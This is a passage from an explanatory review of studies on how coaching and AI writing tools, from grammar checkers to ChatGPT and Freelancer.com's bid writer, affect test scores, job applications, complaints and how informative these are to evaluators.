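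Each section has a standard deviation of about 100 points, so these effects are about a tenth of a standard deviation per section. An effect of that size can decide the outcome for an applicant near a cut-off, but it can hardly change how well the test sorts applicants overall.

*The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) combined 28 experiments and quasi-experiments on many tests, including some of English as a foreign language. Preparation raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations on average. The estimate for college admissions tests was 0.14 standard deviations, which was not clearly different from zero.

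The kinds of preparation that raised scores give some idea of what people learned. Courses on a general area of knowledge or skill had no measurable effect (−0.04), while courses on the tested subject and drills on the test itself had effects of 0.33 and 0.32. Courses that taught test-taking skills raised scores by 0.35, and courses that didn't raised them by only 0.05. Four studies also gave students a different test of similar abilities, and on that test the benefit almost disappeared (0.06). One of these studies checked whether a course for IELTS, an English test, also raised scores on the Oxford Online Placement Test.

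Hao and colleagues warn that four studies are too few to settle whether gains transfer, but the pattern suggests that people mostly learned things specific to the test they were preparing for. They may still have learned more than tricks, since preparing for an exam that covers algebra can teach someone algebra.

Familiarity doesn't seem to explain the gains either. If it did, people new to a test would benefit most, because they have the most to learn about its format. But preparation had an effect of 0.69 on students with previous experience of the test or of preparing for it, and 0.06 on students without any. The larger figure comes from only four studies, but Briggs also found no significant benefit from SAT courses for students who hadn't taken the PSAT first.

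### Free and paid coaching for medical school

A situational judgement test is closer to an interview than the tests discussed so far, which mostly had questions with one correct answer. Applicants read about a situation, such as a difficult conversation with a patient, and choose the best response. Belgium's government-run entrance exam for medical school included a test of this kind. In *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity of Situational Judgment Tests*, Stemig, Sackett and Lievens (2015) asked 1,085 first-time applicants in 2008 how they had prepared.

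The test's developers offered a free booklet of about ten practice questions with answers. Medical schools held free information sessions to attract students who would pass. Applicants could also pay for websites or tutors. The table compares the scores of applicants who used each kind of help with those of applicants who didn't.

| Kind of help | Share of applicants | Difference in score (standard deviations) |
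|---|---|---|
| Free information session at a university | 41% | +0.51 |
| Exercises in the free official booklet | 69% | +0.39 |
| Paid website | 18% | +0.16 |
| Informal help from friends or family | 40% | +0.12 |
| Paid tutor | 8% | −0.19 |

Applicants chose their own form of help, so some of the differences between the groups reflect who chose which kind. For example, applicants with better school records were slightly more likely to attend the free sessions. Adjusting for school record and parents' education changed little (the figure for the sessions fell to 0.46), but it can't account for motivation. The official help probably did work better than the paid help, since the people providing it knew what the test's scoring rewarded, while anyone could work as a paid tutor.

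The researchers then compared test scores with grades in medical school courses on interpersonal skills, which they had for 154 students. The correlation was .17, or .15 after they adjusted for coaching, so coaching didn't noticeably weaken the test's predictions. But with so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the .17 correlation runs from about .01 to .32, so the study could have detected only a very large change.

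Stemig and colleagues also asked whether students who had prepared were better at dealing with people afterwards, and concluded that mostly they weren't. Only the booklet had a statistically significant link with later grades, and they suspect this is because conscientious students both did the exercises and worked harder at medical school. But the evidence against real learning is weak, because students who had attended an information session later had grades about a third of a standard deviation higher than otherwise similar students, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

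Applicants with more educated parents were more likely to pay for a tutor and also more likely to attend the free sessions.

### Interview coaching and faking

Interview coaches usually explain the kinds of questions interviewers ask, run practice interviews and give feedback. In *How does coaching interviewees affect the validity of a structured interview?*, Maurer, Solamon and Lippstreu (2008) distinguish coaching that helps people find the relevant content and describe it accurately from coaching that teaches them to manipulate their scores by other means. They studied the first kind among 146 public safety workers who faced a panel interview about how they would handle job situations.

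Interview scores were more reliable and predicted performance better for coached workers than for uncoached ones, as would be expected if coaching removed noise, for example by helping a competent worker who might otherwise have misunderstood a question. However, the sample was small. If the groups were the same size, a difference in correlations of less than about .3 could easily be due to chance. The result also can't be extended to coaches who teach people what to pretend.

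In a 2007 study by Levashina and Campion, at least 93% of undergraduate job candidates admitted to using at least one faking tactic in a recent interview. "Faking" here covers any intentional distortion, from slight exaggeration to outright lies, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly all of them lied outright. Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) report this figure in *Tell me sweet little lies* and add that interviewers are poor at detecting faking.

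Buehl and colleagues tested how faking affects interview validity by interviewing 111 German psychology students twice. In one interview, a student interviewer met them in a departmental kitchen and asked them to answer honestly. In the other, a faculty member interviewed them in a conference room, and they had to present themselves as well as possible, as if applying to an attractive master's programme. The best 5% won €50. The researchers varied which interview came first.

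Scores rose from 3.20 to 3.62 on a five-point scale when students acted as applicants, an increase of more than one standard deviation. The standard deviation fell from 0.32 to 0.24. The effect on the scores' correlations with other measures varied by measure.

| Correlation of interview score with | Honest interview | Applicant interview |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | .15 | .34 |
| Fellow students' ratings of academic performance | .01 | .24 |
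| Self-reported helpfulness at university | .51 | .13 |

The applicant interview predicted academic performance better, even though it had narrowed the differences between students. Buehl and colleagues argue that presenting oneself well in an interview requires some of the same abilities as academic work, because an applicant has to work out what a question is testing and produce a suitable answer within seconds. In line with this, students with higher cognitive ability improved slightly more, as did those better at identifying what the questions were testing. The improvement correlated at .31 with grades. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, gaming ability and the ability of interest were positively correlated, so gaming made the interview more informative about the ability of interest.

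It also made the interview much less informative about whether people help others. Students' answers reflected their personalities in the honest interview, but in the applicant interview nearly everyone could describe how a good colleague behaves. An employer can therefore learn more about how capable applicants are, and less about how helpful they are, from the same answers.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the interviewers and rooms also differed, and the interviewer in the applicant condition gave more encouraging nods. After the researchers adjusted for the interviewers' behaviour, the difference for grades narrowly missed statistical significance, while the other two differences remained significant. The students also reported only moderate faking, averaging 2.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.3 in the honest interview, so some of their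 improvement may have come from trying harder.

### What carries over to AI coaches

Measuring the effect of an AI coach requires a comparison group. SAT coaching companies' figures are misleading because they lack one. The distinction between familiarity, skill and tricks also applies to AI coaching. A chatbot that explains what an interviewer's question is about can do what the Belgian booklet did, while one that supplies a convincing story about leadership teaches a trick at best.

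Older coaching did little damage to validity, mainly because its effects were small. They were small because applicants sat a supervised exam alone and could use only what they had remembered and learned from the course. In Israel, about 40 hours of work raised the average score by only a quarter of a standard deviation. When applicants write an essay at home, a coach, including a chatbot, can write it for them. The applicant then doesn't need to learn anything, and the improvement can be as large as the gap between her own writing and the chatbot's.

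Larger gains from tricks make scores disproportionately worse at predicting later performance. If half the applicants gain a quarter of a standard deviation from tricks, the correlation between scores and later performance falls by less than 1%, but if they gain one and a half standard deviations, it falls by a fifth. The Israeli and American results are therefore reassuring about AI tutoring for supervised tests, but they provide almost no evidence about personal statements and cover letters.

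Interviews fall in between. Someone who rehearses with a chatbot and then answers alone is in much the same position as the workers in Maurer and colleagues' study, though practice with AI may not teach people as much as practice with a human coach. The students in Buehl and colleagues' experiment had to think quickly to impress their interviewer, which is probably why their improvement was related to their grades. Applicants who get answers from a chatbot during the interview don't have to think quickly.

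## Editing help that makes an applicant easier to judge

Correcting the writing is the mildest help a tool can give with an application written at home. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, give two reasons why a better-written résumé might bring more job offers. The clarity view is that good writing helps an employer see the skills and experience the résumé describes. The signalling view is that the employer takes the writing itself as evidence of ability, perhaps because careful people make fewer mistakes.

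Under both views, applicants with an editing tool will get more jobs, but the views differ on whether employers will be disappointed with the people they hire. If employers were relying on the writing as a signal of ability, they will be, because some of those people will turn out less able than their corrected résumés suggested. If the tool only made the résumés easier to understand, they won't be.

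The clarity view also needs a different model from Spence's, in which signals work because able people can produce them more easily. Wiles and colleagues assume that clear writing is no easier for able people than for anyone else. But only able people have something good to reveal, so the others gain nothing by writing clearly.

Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants would each produce 2 units of value for an employer, the other 50 would each produce 1, and only 20 of the more able applicants write clear résumés. The employer pays those 20 people 2 each and pays the other 80 their average, 1.375. If an editing tool helps another 20 able applicants write clearly, the employer can identify 40 able applicants instead of 20. Those 40 earn 2 each, and pay for the remaining 60 falls to about 1.17. The argument fails for tools that generate text, because they can make a less able applicant's résumé look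 just as good. Tools that only correct text can't easily do that.

### Half a million freelancers

Wiles and colleagues ran their experiment on a large online marketplace for freelance work in June and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. They randomly gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers a writing tool while they filled in their profiles, which serve as résumés on the site. The tool underlined likely mistakes and suggested corrections to spelling, grammar, word choice and style. It couldn't answer questions or write paragraphs. The main analysis covers the 194,700 people who wrote something in their profile and got the marketplace's approval. Their profiles averaged only 70 words, and over 80% of them lived in countries where English is not the native language.

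| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hired within about a month | 3.09% | 3.34% |
| Average pay in hourly jobs | $17.25 | $19.01 |
| Average private rating from employers (1–10) | 8.63 | 8.56 |
| Written reviews that were positive or neutral | 86% | 87% |
| Hired again by the same employer | 7.9% | 7.6% |

Applicants who wrote their profiles with the tool had 5% fewer errors in them and were 8% more likely to find work (95% confidence interval, 3% to 13%). They didn't apply for more jobs or ask for more money, so the increase came from employers' choices.

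The 10% rise in pay is harder to interpret. Freelancers on the site set their own rates and rarely bargain, so employers must have hired more expensive people rather than paid the same people more. If the tool had only added 8% more workers to those who would have found work anyway, the extra workers would have had to earn about $41 an hour to raise average pay by 10%, but the average bid was $24. Either the tool also changed which of the other applicants employers chose, or chance inflated the estimate, which has a confidence interval of about 1% to 20%.

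### How much disappointment the experiment could have missed

After each job, employers gave the freelancer a private score that only the marketplace saw. This score was more informative than the public star ratings, which averaged over 4.75 out of 5. Wiles and colleagues also used software to classify the written reviews as positive, neutral or negative, and checked how many hours freelancers worked and whether employers rehired them. The tool had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures.

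They calculate that the experiment could reliably have detected a fall of 0.48 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation, in the average private score. But about 100 of every 108 people hired with the tool would have been hired without it. If the other eight were each 2 points worse, the average would drop by only 0.15 points, too little to detect reliably. For the average to drop by 0.48, those eight would each have to be about 6.5 points worse, on a scale from 1 to 10.

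The average fell by 0.08, which would make the extra hires about 1 point worse than the rest. Given the margin of error, they could have been 3 points worse or 1 point better. Wiles and colleagues ran a simulation of the same question and concluded that it would be surprising if the extra hires were a standard deviation (2.4 points) worse. So the extra hires are unlikely to have been disastrous, but employers could have been moderately disappointed in them without the ratings showing it. If the tool changed more hires than these eight in 108, as the pay data weakly suggest, the ratings are a more sensitive test than this calculation implies. Employers were also paying more per hour, which should have made them harder to please.

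Even if employers were just as satisfied, clarity isn't the only possible explanation. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that employers may have been wrong to treat poor writing as a sign of low ability, in which case the tool protected applicants from a prejudice. Under either explanation, correcting the text didn't harm employers. Too few writers found work for the results to settle the matter for writing jobs, where the signalling view is most plausible.

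The experiment also can't show what would happen if everyone had the tool. Some people who used it may have taken jobs from people who didn't, so the 8% advantage could shrink or disappear. Wiles and colleagues disclose that the marketplace funded two of them, though the maker of the writing tool funded none of them.

### Students with a chatbot

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that could do much more than correct writing. In spring 2024 they invited 137 students at two Dutch universities, Tilburg and Utrecht, to spend about an hour writing a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A random half could use ChatGPT 3.5, after ten minutes of advice on how to prompt it. The rest got ten minutes of advice on using LinkedIn and couldn't open AI sites. The three best letters won prizes of €200 to €500, and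 recruiters could ask to meet promising applicants.

Two recruiters from the chosen firm graded each letter without knowing that some were written with ChatGPT. They graded these letters 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others (p < 0.10). The improvement was largest among the weakest letters, at 0.32 standard deviations at the 10th percentile. But the recruiters were not clearly more willing to interview the applicants who used ChatGPT.

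Abbas Nejad and colleagues explain this by which parts of the letters improved. Introductions and closings got better grades, but recruiters' interest in an interview depended mainly on the motivation section and on layout and clarity. The motivation section didn't clearly improve, even though nearly three quarters of the students asked ChatGPT for help with its content. Their explanation is plausible, since a chatbot has no information about why a student wants to work at Philips, but the evidence for it is weak. Grades for the motivation section rose by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for introductions, and with so few students that difference could easily be chance.

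The result for invitations is just as uncertain. Recruiters said they would probably interview 28% of the students without ChatGPT. The confidence interval for ChatGPT's effect ranges from cutting the odds of this answer by more than half to more than doubling them. An increase of 8%, like the one Wiles and colleagues found in hiring, would have been too small for this study to detect.

The change in the writing is better established. Students without ChatGPT made about 12 grammar and spelling errors per letter, and ChatGPT removed more than a third of them. It also used longer words, and the letters' score on a standard test of reading ease fell by 12%. Recruiters' grades for layout and clarity didn't clearly rise, perhaps because the letters had fewer errors but were harder to read. The freelancers' profiles, by contrast, became more correct and easier to read.

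Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that letters became less informative because the weakest letters improved most. This is evidence that the letters became closer in quality, which doesn't necessarily make them less informative. The researchers ranked letters by recruiters' grades, and some of the lowest-graded letters may have come from able students who present themselves badly.

### Recruiters who know which letters are unaided

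The second experiment tested how recruiters respond when they know about the AI. Abbas Nejad and colleagues hired 401 recruiters from the UK and elsewhere in Europe through Prolific, and each recruiter graded five of the students' letters. The researchers told one group nothing about ChatGPT. They told a second group that some letters had been written with it and asked them to guess which, and they told a third group which letters those were.

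Recruiters who guessed whether a letter involved ChatGPT were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Across all letters, knowing which ones involved ChatGPT made no clear difference to the overall grades. But among the strongest letters, recruiters who knew preferred the unaided ones by 0.44 standard deviations and were more willing to interview their writers.

Recruiters who had heard nothing about ChatGPT preferred the same unaided letters by 0.48, so this preference may not be a reward for honest work. The experiment used only 12 letters, including two strong ones written with ChatGPT and two without, and the unaided pair may have been better. The preference was weakest, at 0.28, among recruiters who knew that some letters were AI-assisted but not which. They graded the strong unaided letters about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than recruiters who knew which letters were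 unaided (p = 0.05). Knowing this therefore seems to have removed a suspicion that fell on good writers. This fits the earlier model of hidden AI use, in which an evaluator who can't tell who used AI underrates the people who didn't.

### An estimate of the cost to the labour market

Abbas Nejad and colleagues also estimate how much harm such confusion could do. In their model, the most productive firms gain most from hiring the most able workers, so total output is highest when they hire them. Each worker sends every firm the same application, whose quality is her ability plus noise. AI improves weak applications the most and leaves the very best unchanged, and firms can't tell who used it.

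The size of the improvement comes from the first experiment, where AI shrank the differences between letters to 61% of what they had been. If the best possible letter scores 10, AI turns a 5 into about a 7. A firm that sees a 7 can't tell whether the applicant wrote it unaided or AI raised it from a 5, so it rates the applicant somewhere in between.

The loss peaks at 0.8% of output when about 80% of applicants use AI, and is about 0.4% when half of them do. It disappears when all applicants use it, because firms then know that every 7 was a 5 before AI and can correct for the change. The loss is also smaller if stronger applicants use AI more than weaker ones, since AI changes stronger applicants' letters less.

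The 0.8% figure is best read as the possible size of the loss if AI does nothing to make applicants clearer. It doesn't show that AI harms hiring, because the model gives AI no way to help. In the model, AI always compresses ability and noise together, whereas an editor who corrects an able applicant's grammar removes only noise. Once hidden AI use is added, firms can only lose information. The figure also depends on the assumption that good firms and good workers gain a lot from finding each other.

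### Complaints to financial firms

Both views apply to job applications because an employer may care about both the facts and the writer. Someone who handles complaints at a bank mainly needs the facts. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) studied 1.13 million complaints that Americans submitted to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that passes them to the firms concerned. An AI detector classed almost none of the complaints as AI-written before ChatGPT's release, and 9.8% by March 2024.

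After ChatGPT's release, firms offered money or some other remedy in response to 49.3% of the complaints that were probably AI-written and 39.9% of those that were probably not. AI users may differ from other people or have different complaints, so Shin and colleagues used the share of households with internet access in each postal area and the share of residents who speak another language at home. Both predict AI use, and neither predicted the outcome of complaints before ChatGPT existed. They estimate that AI raised the chance of a remedy by 6.9 percentage points (confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

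That interval is too narrow to accept as reported. Facts about a neighbourhood are a poor guide to which of its residents used ChatGPT, and alone would leave an uncertainty of tens of points. Most of the apparent precision must come from directly comparing the two kinds of complaint and from the assumed form of the statistical model.

The evidence for a causal effect therefore comes more from three experiments with 1,010 people. Shin and colleagues had ChatGPT edit real complaints without changing the facts, then asked participants how likely they would be to offer compensation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Editing raised their ratings by 0.31 points in the first experiment and by 0.32 among people who had worked in finance. When editing didn't lengthen the complaints, the effect was 0.17 points. For comparison, in a pilot study, complaints that had won money scored 0.53 points higher than those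 that hadn't.

Better presentation seems to win more relief, but it is less certain that clarity is the reason. ChatGPT edited complaints for clarity, coherence or professionalism, and each kind of edit improved all three. Participants may have understood the problem better, or they may have been more willing to believe someone who wrote like a professional. A real firm may also expect a customer who writes well to take the matter further. Shin and colleagues describe the effect as one of surface cues. An increase in relief also doesn't show whether editing makes judgments more accurate, which depends on whether it helps justified complaints more than unjustified ones.

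These results also describe a system that has since changed. The bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, and Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the bureau blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers. Berry also reports that in August 2026 the bureau said it would stop publishing the text of complaints. That will make it harder to learn whether firms have begun to discount polished complaints.

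### Why the results differ

| | Freelancers | Students | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI did | Suggested corrections | Corrected, rewrote or generated text | Edited text, and probably wrote much of it outside the experiments |
| Who used it | Mostly people in non-English-speaking countries | Students on degrees taught in English | US consumers, at first mainly in areas with more non-English speakers |
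| Did evaluators expect AI? | Probably not, in 2021 | Probably, by 2024 | Unknown |
| Outcome | 8% more likely to be hired | No clear change in interest in an interview | About 7 points more likely to get a remedy |

The students' result is too imprecise to contradict the other two, but there is good reason to expect a smaller benefit for them because they had less to correct. Abbas Nejad and colleagues put the error rate without AI at 2.8% for their students and 8.0% for the freelancers. Editing can also help a short profile that an employer struggles to follow much more than a competent 430-word letter.

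The tools also differed in what they could add. A corrected profile still contains only what the freelancer chose to say, so the employer mostly loses evidence about spelling and grammar. ChatGPT can provide the argument for hiring someone as well as the wording, and in the generated bids on Freelancer.com that Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied, it can also tailor the bid to the job. It can work as an editor too, as it did in the complaint experiments, because the researchers told it to keep the facts fixed.

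Who benefits from editing help depends on what evaluators expect. Employers in 2021 had little reason to suspect that an applicant had help with a tidy profile, so correction gave some freelancers an advantage over others. The recruiters in the second Dutch experiment, by contrast, believed that 61% of applicants used AI. Once evaluators expect correct prose from everyone, it no longer impresses them much, but an able applicant with poor English may still need an editor to avoid being misjudged.

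## Tailored applications that no longer take effort

Tailoring an application to a particular job used to require reading the posting and thinking about it. A grammar checker still leaves the applicant to decide what to say, but other software can write the whole application. The best evidence on the effects of such software comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for one-off tasks such as building a web page. Two research teams obtained the site's internal records from before and after it added a button that writes freelancers' applications for them.

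### How hiring works on Freelancer.com

An employer posts a short job description and a budget. Freelancers bid a price and submit a written proposal that serves as a cover letter. The site ranks the applications mostly by each freelancer's past reviews, ignoring the price and the text. The employer reads some of them, may open a private chat with a few applicants, and hires one person or nobody.

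In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin says that employers receive about 60 applications within a few minutes. Galdin and Silbert found that over 99.9% of applications came from freelancers who had never worked for the employer, so the proposal was one of the few clues to how well a freelancer would do the job.

On 19 April 2023, the site launched the AI Bid Writer. With one click, it generates a proposal from the job posting and the freelancer's profile, and the freelancer can edit the proposal or send it unchanged. Employers couldn't see who had the tool or who had used it. Only members on plans costing about $9 a month or more had access, but they sent 85% of the applications studied in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025).

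That study covers 5.5 million letters for about 107,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from January to September 2023. After the launch, freelancers wrote 17% of all letters with the tool. They sent over three quarters of these within a minute of clicking the button.

### What the tool did for the people who used it

Cui and colleagues compared how results changed after the launch for freelancers with and without access. Their sample was about 17,800 people who applied both before and after the launch and whose access didn't otherwise change. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much better chatbot than its predecessor, only a month earlier, which could also have affected the results. The researchers allowed GPT-4 to affect the two groups differently, but assumed that the difference had settled by the launch.

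| | Effect of having access | Effect of using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring (standard deviations) | +0.16 | +1.36 |
| Chance of a callback (percentage points) | +0.43 | +3.56 |

Tailoring here means the number of distinctive words a letter shares with the posting, and a callback means that the employer opened a private chat. The effects of using the tool are much larger than the effects of having access to it because access led people to use it for only about 12% of their letters. If access helped only through those letters, its average effect on them must have been about eight times its average effect across all letters.

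Without the tool, about 7% of letters led to a callback, so an extra 3.56 percentage points is a rise of 51%. Cui and colleagues describe this result as significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level, although their published standard error implies a p-value of about 0.04. Either way, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 6.9 points, or from almost no effect to nearly double the callbacks. It also depends heavily on the adjustment for GPT-4, and rises to 6.8 points without it. The estimates for job offers were too imprecise to show whether the tool had an effect.

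As with the grammar checker, some of the gain probably came from displacing other freelancers. The benefit also faded after about two months, although the letters stayed just as tailored. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers had learned to recognise AI-written letters. Employers may also have stopped rewarding tailoring, whether a person or AI wrote the letter.

The freelancers who had tailored their letters least improved the most. Those who were one standard deviation above average at tailoring improved about a third less than the average freelancer. This narrowing of the gap alone doesn't show that letters became less informative. That has to be checked against employers' choices and, better still, against how the work turned out.

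### How much less tailoring came to count

Before the launch, better-tailored letters brought more callbacks and job offers, even among letters by the same person. After the launch, employers across the market responded less to tailoring. Its link with callbacks was 51% weaker, and its link with offers was 79% weaker. The 51% rise in callbacks that a freelancer gained by using the tool is a separate result, and the matching figures are a coincidence.

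Both falls are somewhat overstated because they are measured for a fixed difference in tailoring, and letters differed more in tailoring after the launch. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the falls per standard deviation of tailoring at no more than about 40% for callbacks and 74% for offers. But ChatGPT was already available throughout the "before" period, so these figures may miss some earlier decline.

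Galdin and Silbert's records cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250. They run from January 2021, well before ChatGPT, to July 2024. To measure tailoring more directly, the researchers had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, read each proposal next to the job posting and answer nine questions with a 0, 1 or 2.

Five of the questions are about tailoring, such as whether the freelancer has read the details, avoided stock phrases and understood the goal. The other four are about relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring questions count double, and the final score runs from 0 to 18. If a proposal is almost identical to another one by the same person, its tailoring answers count as 0. A proposal that gets a 1 on every question scores 9, but a pasted copy of it scores 2.6. In a small check, the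 model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on the posting and her application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half for a proposal of about 90 words. The measure doesn't capture what she did in that time, and it was unusable for about 30% of applications. Still, the same freelancer usually scored higher when she took longer. Doubling her time added only about 0.4 points, so the score was a noisy sign of effort.

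To measure the value of tailoring in dollars, they estimated how a freelancer's chance of getting the job rises with her score and falls with her bid. Before ChatGPT, raising the score by one standard deviation helped as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same increase was worth $14.85. This 42% drop is close to the adjusted figure for callbacks in the other study.

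| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Average time per application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Value of a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a reputation one standard deviation higher | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Extra chance of a five-star job per point of score | 1.6 points | 0.3 points (not clearly above zero) |
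| Extra chance of a five-star job if time doubles | 3.5 points | 3.2 points |

Proposals written with the site's tool scored 11.9 on average. Scores became more varied, not less, because some freelancers used AI and others didn't.

Before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailoring but placed no clear value on the four general qualities, which include clear English. This supports the signalling view more than the clarity view, at least for proposals. The earlier grammar-checker experiment supported the clarity view, but it dealt with profiles. Freelancers write a profile once and use it for every job, so a well-written one doesn't show effort on a particular application.

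### Time still predicted good work

Employers may have responded less to tailoring because they had more applications to read. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, so employers may have skimmed them. The proposals also became less informative. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but in 2024 this link had almost disappeared.

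Freelancers who spent longer on an application were still more likely to finish with five stars, by about as much as before. People who take more care over an application presumably also take more care over the work, or choose jobs that suit them better. But employers could no longer tell from the text who had spent longer. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took more time scored slightly lower.

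Cui and colleagues similarly found that when a freelancer spent 3.5 minutes longer than usual editing an AI draft, her chance of a job offer was 0.31 percentage points higher. The average chance was 0.6%. The editing may have improved the letter in ways that neither measure of tailoring captures. She may also have spent longer on jobs she was already more likely to get, so the result doesn't prove that editing helps.

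Both findings about five-star ratings come only from people who got the job, about 8,200 before ChatGPT and 1,700 in 2024. An employer who hires someone despite a poor proposal usually has some other reason to choose them, so the link between proposals and ratings may look weaker among hired people than it would among all applicants. But this problem existed in both periods, so it is unlikely to explain why the link disappeared.

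### A simulated market without written signals

These results don't show whether able freelancers lost work to less able ones. The site's records don't measure ability, and AI may also have changed which jobs employers post and how quickly freelancers can do them. To isolate the effect of losing written signals, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT.

In the model, each freelancer chooses a bid and how long to spend on the proposal. She wants to maximise

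chance of being hired × (bid − cost of doing the job) − burden of writing

where the burden grows with the square of the time she spends and is smaller for abler people. This is Spence's assumption that signals cost able people less.

The researchers then inferred freelancers' ability from their behavior. Suppose two freelancers would make the same profit from a job, and another minute on the proposal would improve their chances equally. If one stops after one minute and the other after four, the researchers infer that writing is four times as easy for the second, and therefore that she has more ability. "Ability" here means whatever makes people willing to put time into a proposal, which could include interest in the job or having more free time. Its link with five-star ratings suggests that it reflects something employers care about, but it isn't a test of coding skill.

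The model implies that employers would pay about $52 more for a freelancer whose ability is one standard deviation higher. Proposal scores were a good guide to ability, with a correlation of 0.55. Reputation, country and how quickly someone responded to the posting together accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability. The correlation between scores and ability partly reflects how the model defines ability, since it infers ability from the time people spent on proposals.

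Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with no written signals, so that freelancers competed only on price and on facts such as reputation. Compared with the market before ChatGPT, employers in the simulation hired people in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and people in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they can't easily make up for the loss by bidding less. Those with both high ability and high costs suffered most, and employers hired them 24% less often.

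Yet total surplus, the combined gain to employers and freelancers, falls by only 1%. Employers hire less able freelancers but pay about 5% less, so they end up very slightly better off. Freelancers lose 4% of their surplus, even though they no longer spend time on proposals. As in Spence's example, much of what able people gain from a signal comes at other people's expense, so losing the signal changes who gets the work more than it changes the total gain.

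The 19% and 14% changes come from a simulation and have not been observed. The simulation uses data from before ChatGPT and removes written signals completely. In the real market of 2024, tailoring had lost less than half its value to employers, who could also learn about applicants in private chats, which the model leaves out. The figures are best read as estimates of the effect of losing written signals entirely, and they probably overstate what had happened by 2024.

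Hiring and completion rates changed little. Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to a chat, a hire or a completed project. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the hiring rate was 3% lower in the later period than before ChatGPT, and the completion rate was 1% lower. But a market can fill as many jobs as before with less suitable people, so these rates can't rule out worse matching.

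### Reputation and price

If proposals become less informative, we would expect employers to rely more on other information. On Freelancer.com, they seem to have turned to reputation. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers valued a reputation one standard deviation higher as much as a bid about $28 lower before ChatGPT, and about $46 lower in 2024. Cui and colleagues found a much smaller change soon after the tool's launch. The link between review scores and callbacks grew by 5%, and the link between review scores and offers didn't change.

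Both results could occur without employers trusting reviews more, because reviews largely determine the order in which the site lists applications, and an employer with twice as many applications may stop reading sooner. Either way, newcomers are at much the same disadvantage, since a good proposal used to be one of the few ways for them to stand out. People who had never won a job on the site sent 13% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's sample before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

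The evidence that employers began to choose more on price is weaker. In the simulation, they do so because they know less about applicants' ability. In the real data, an extra dollar on a bid deterred employers about as much in 2024 as before ChatGPT. The average winning bid fell by about 5%, as in the simulation, but the average bid also fell by 4%, and many other things could have lowered prices over those years.

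Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, report that hiring on Upwork, a similar website, shifted towards price. They followed 49,610 freelancers from 2021 to March 2026 and predicted how many contracts each would win from their self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate. They measured how much each kind of information raised or lowered the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the contribution of self-descriptions, credentials and reputation fell by a combined 7.8% in the job categories most exposed to AI, such as translation, relative to categories with no exposure. Reputation accounted for 2.9 points of that fall. The contribution of price rose by 1.1%.

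Demand for freelancers in the most exposed categories also fell by 7.0%, and the contributions have to add up to roughly that change, so these figures don't show that clients care less about credentials and reputation. For example, a translator's profile shows that she is a translator. If clients need fewer translators, her profile will predict fewer contracts, even if those still hiring translators judge credentials exactly as before.

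A comparison of cheaper and more expensive freelancers is more convincing. In the last year of the data, demand had shifted towards cheaper freelancers by about 8% more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the difference was about 3%, which could be due to chance.

The shift towards price on Upwork may have little to do with applications. Siddiq and Zhang had no data on proposals. They attribute the shift to AI making the *work* of different freelancers more alike, which gives clients less reason to pay for the best. Clients may therefore become more sensitive to price even if every proposal is honest and informative. On present evidence, weaker proposals are a more plausible explanation for the move towards reputation on Freelancer.com.

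In a presentation to investors, the company that runs Freelancer.com named AI-powered matching and bid quality as its next priorities (Freelancer, 2026).

### Scientific papers

Academic journals face a similar problem, because editors and reviewers may take good writing as a sign of careful research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. They used software to detect which abstracts were probably written with AI. Researchers who began to use AI then posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar researchers who didn't, depending on the preprint archive.

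The study's main measure of writing is complexity, meaning longer sentences and words, which isn't the same as polish. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or at a conference among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

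A reversed link is still useful to a reader who knows which papers were AI-assisted, because they could treat complex prose as a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other. When AI use is hidden, the two links partly cancel out.

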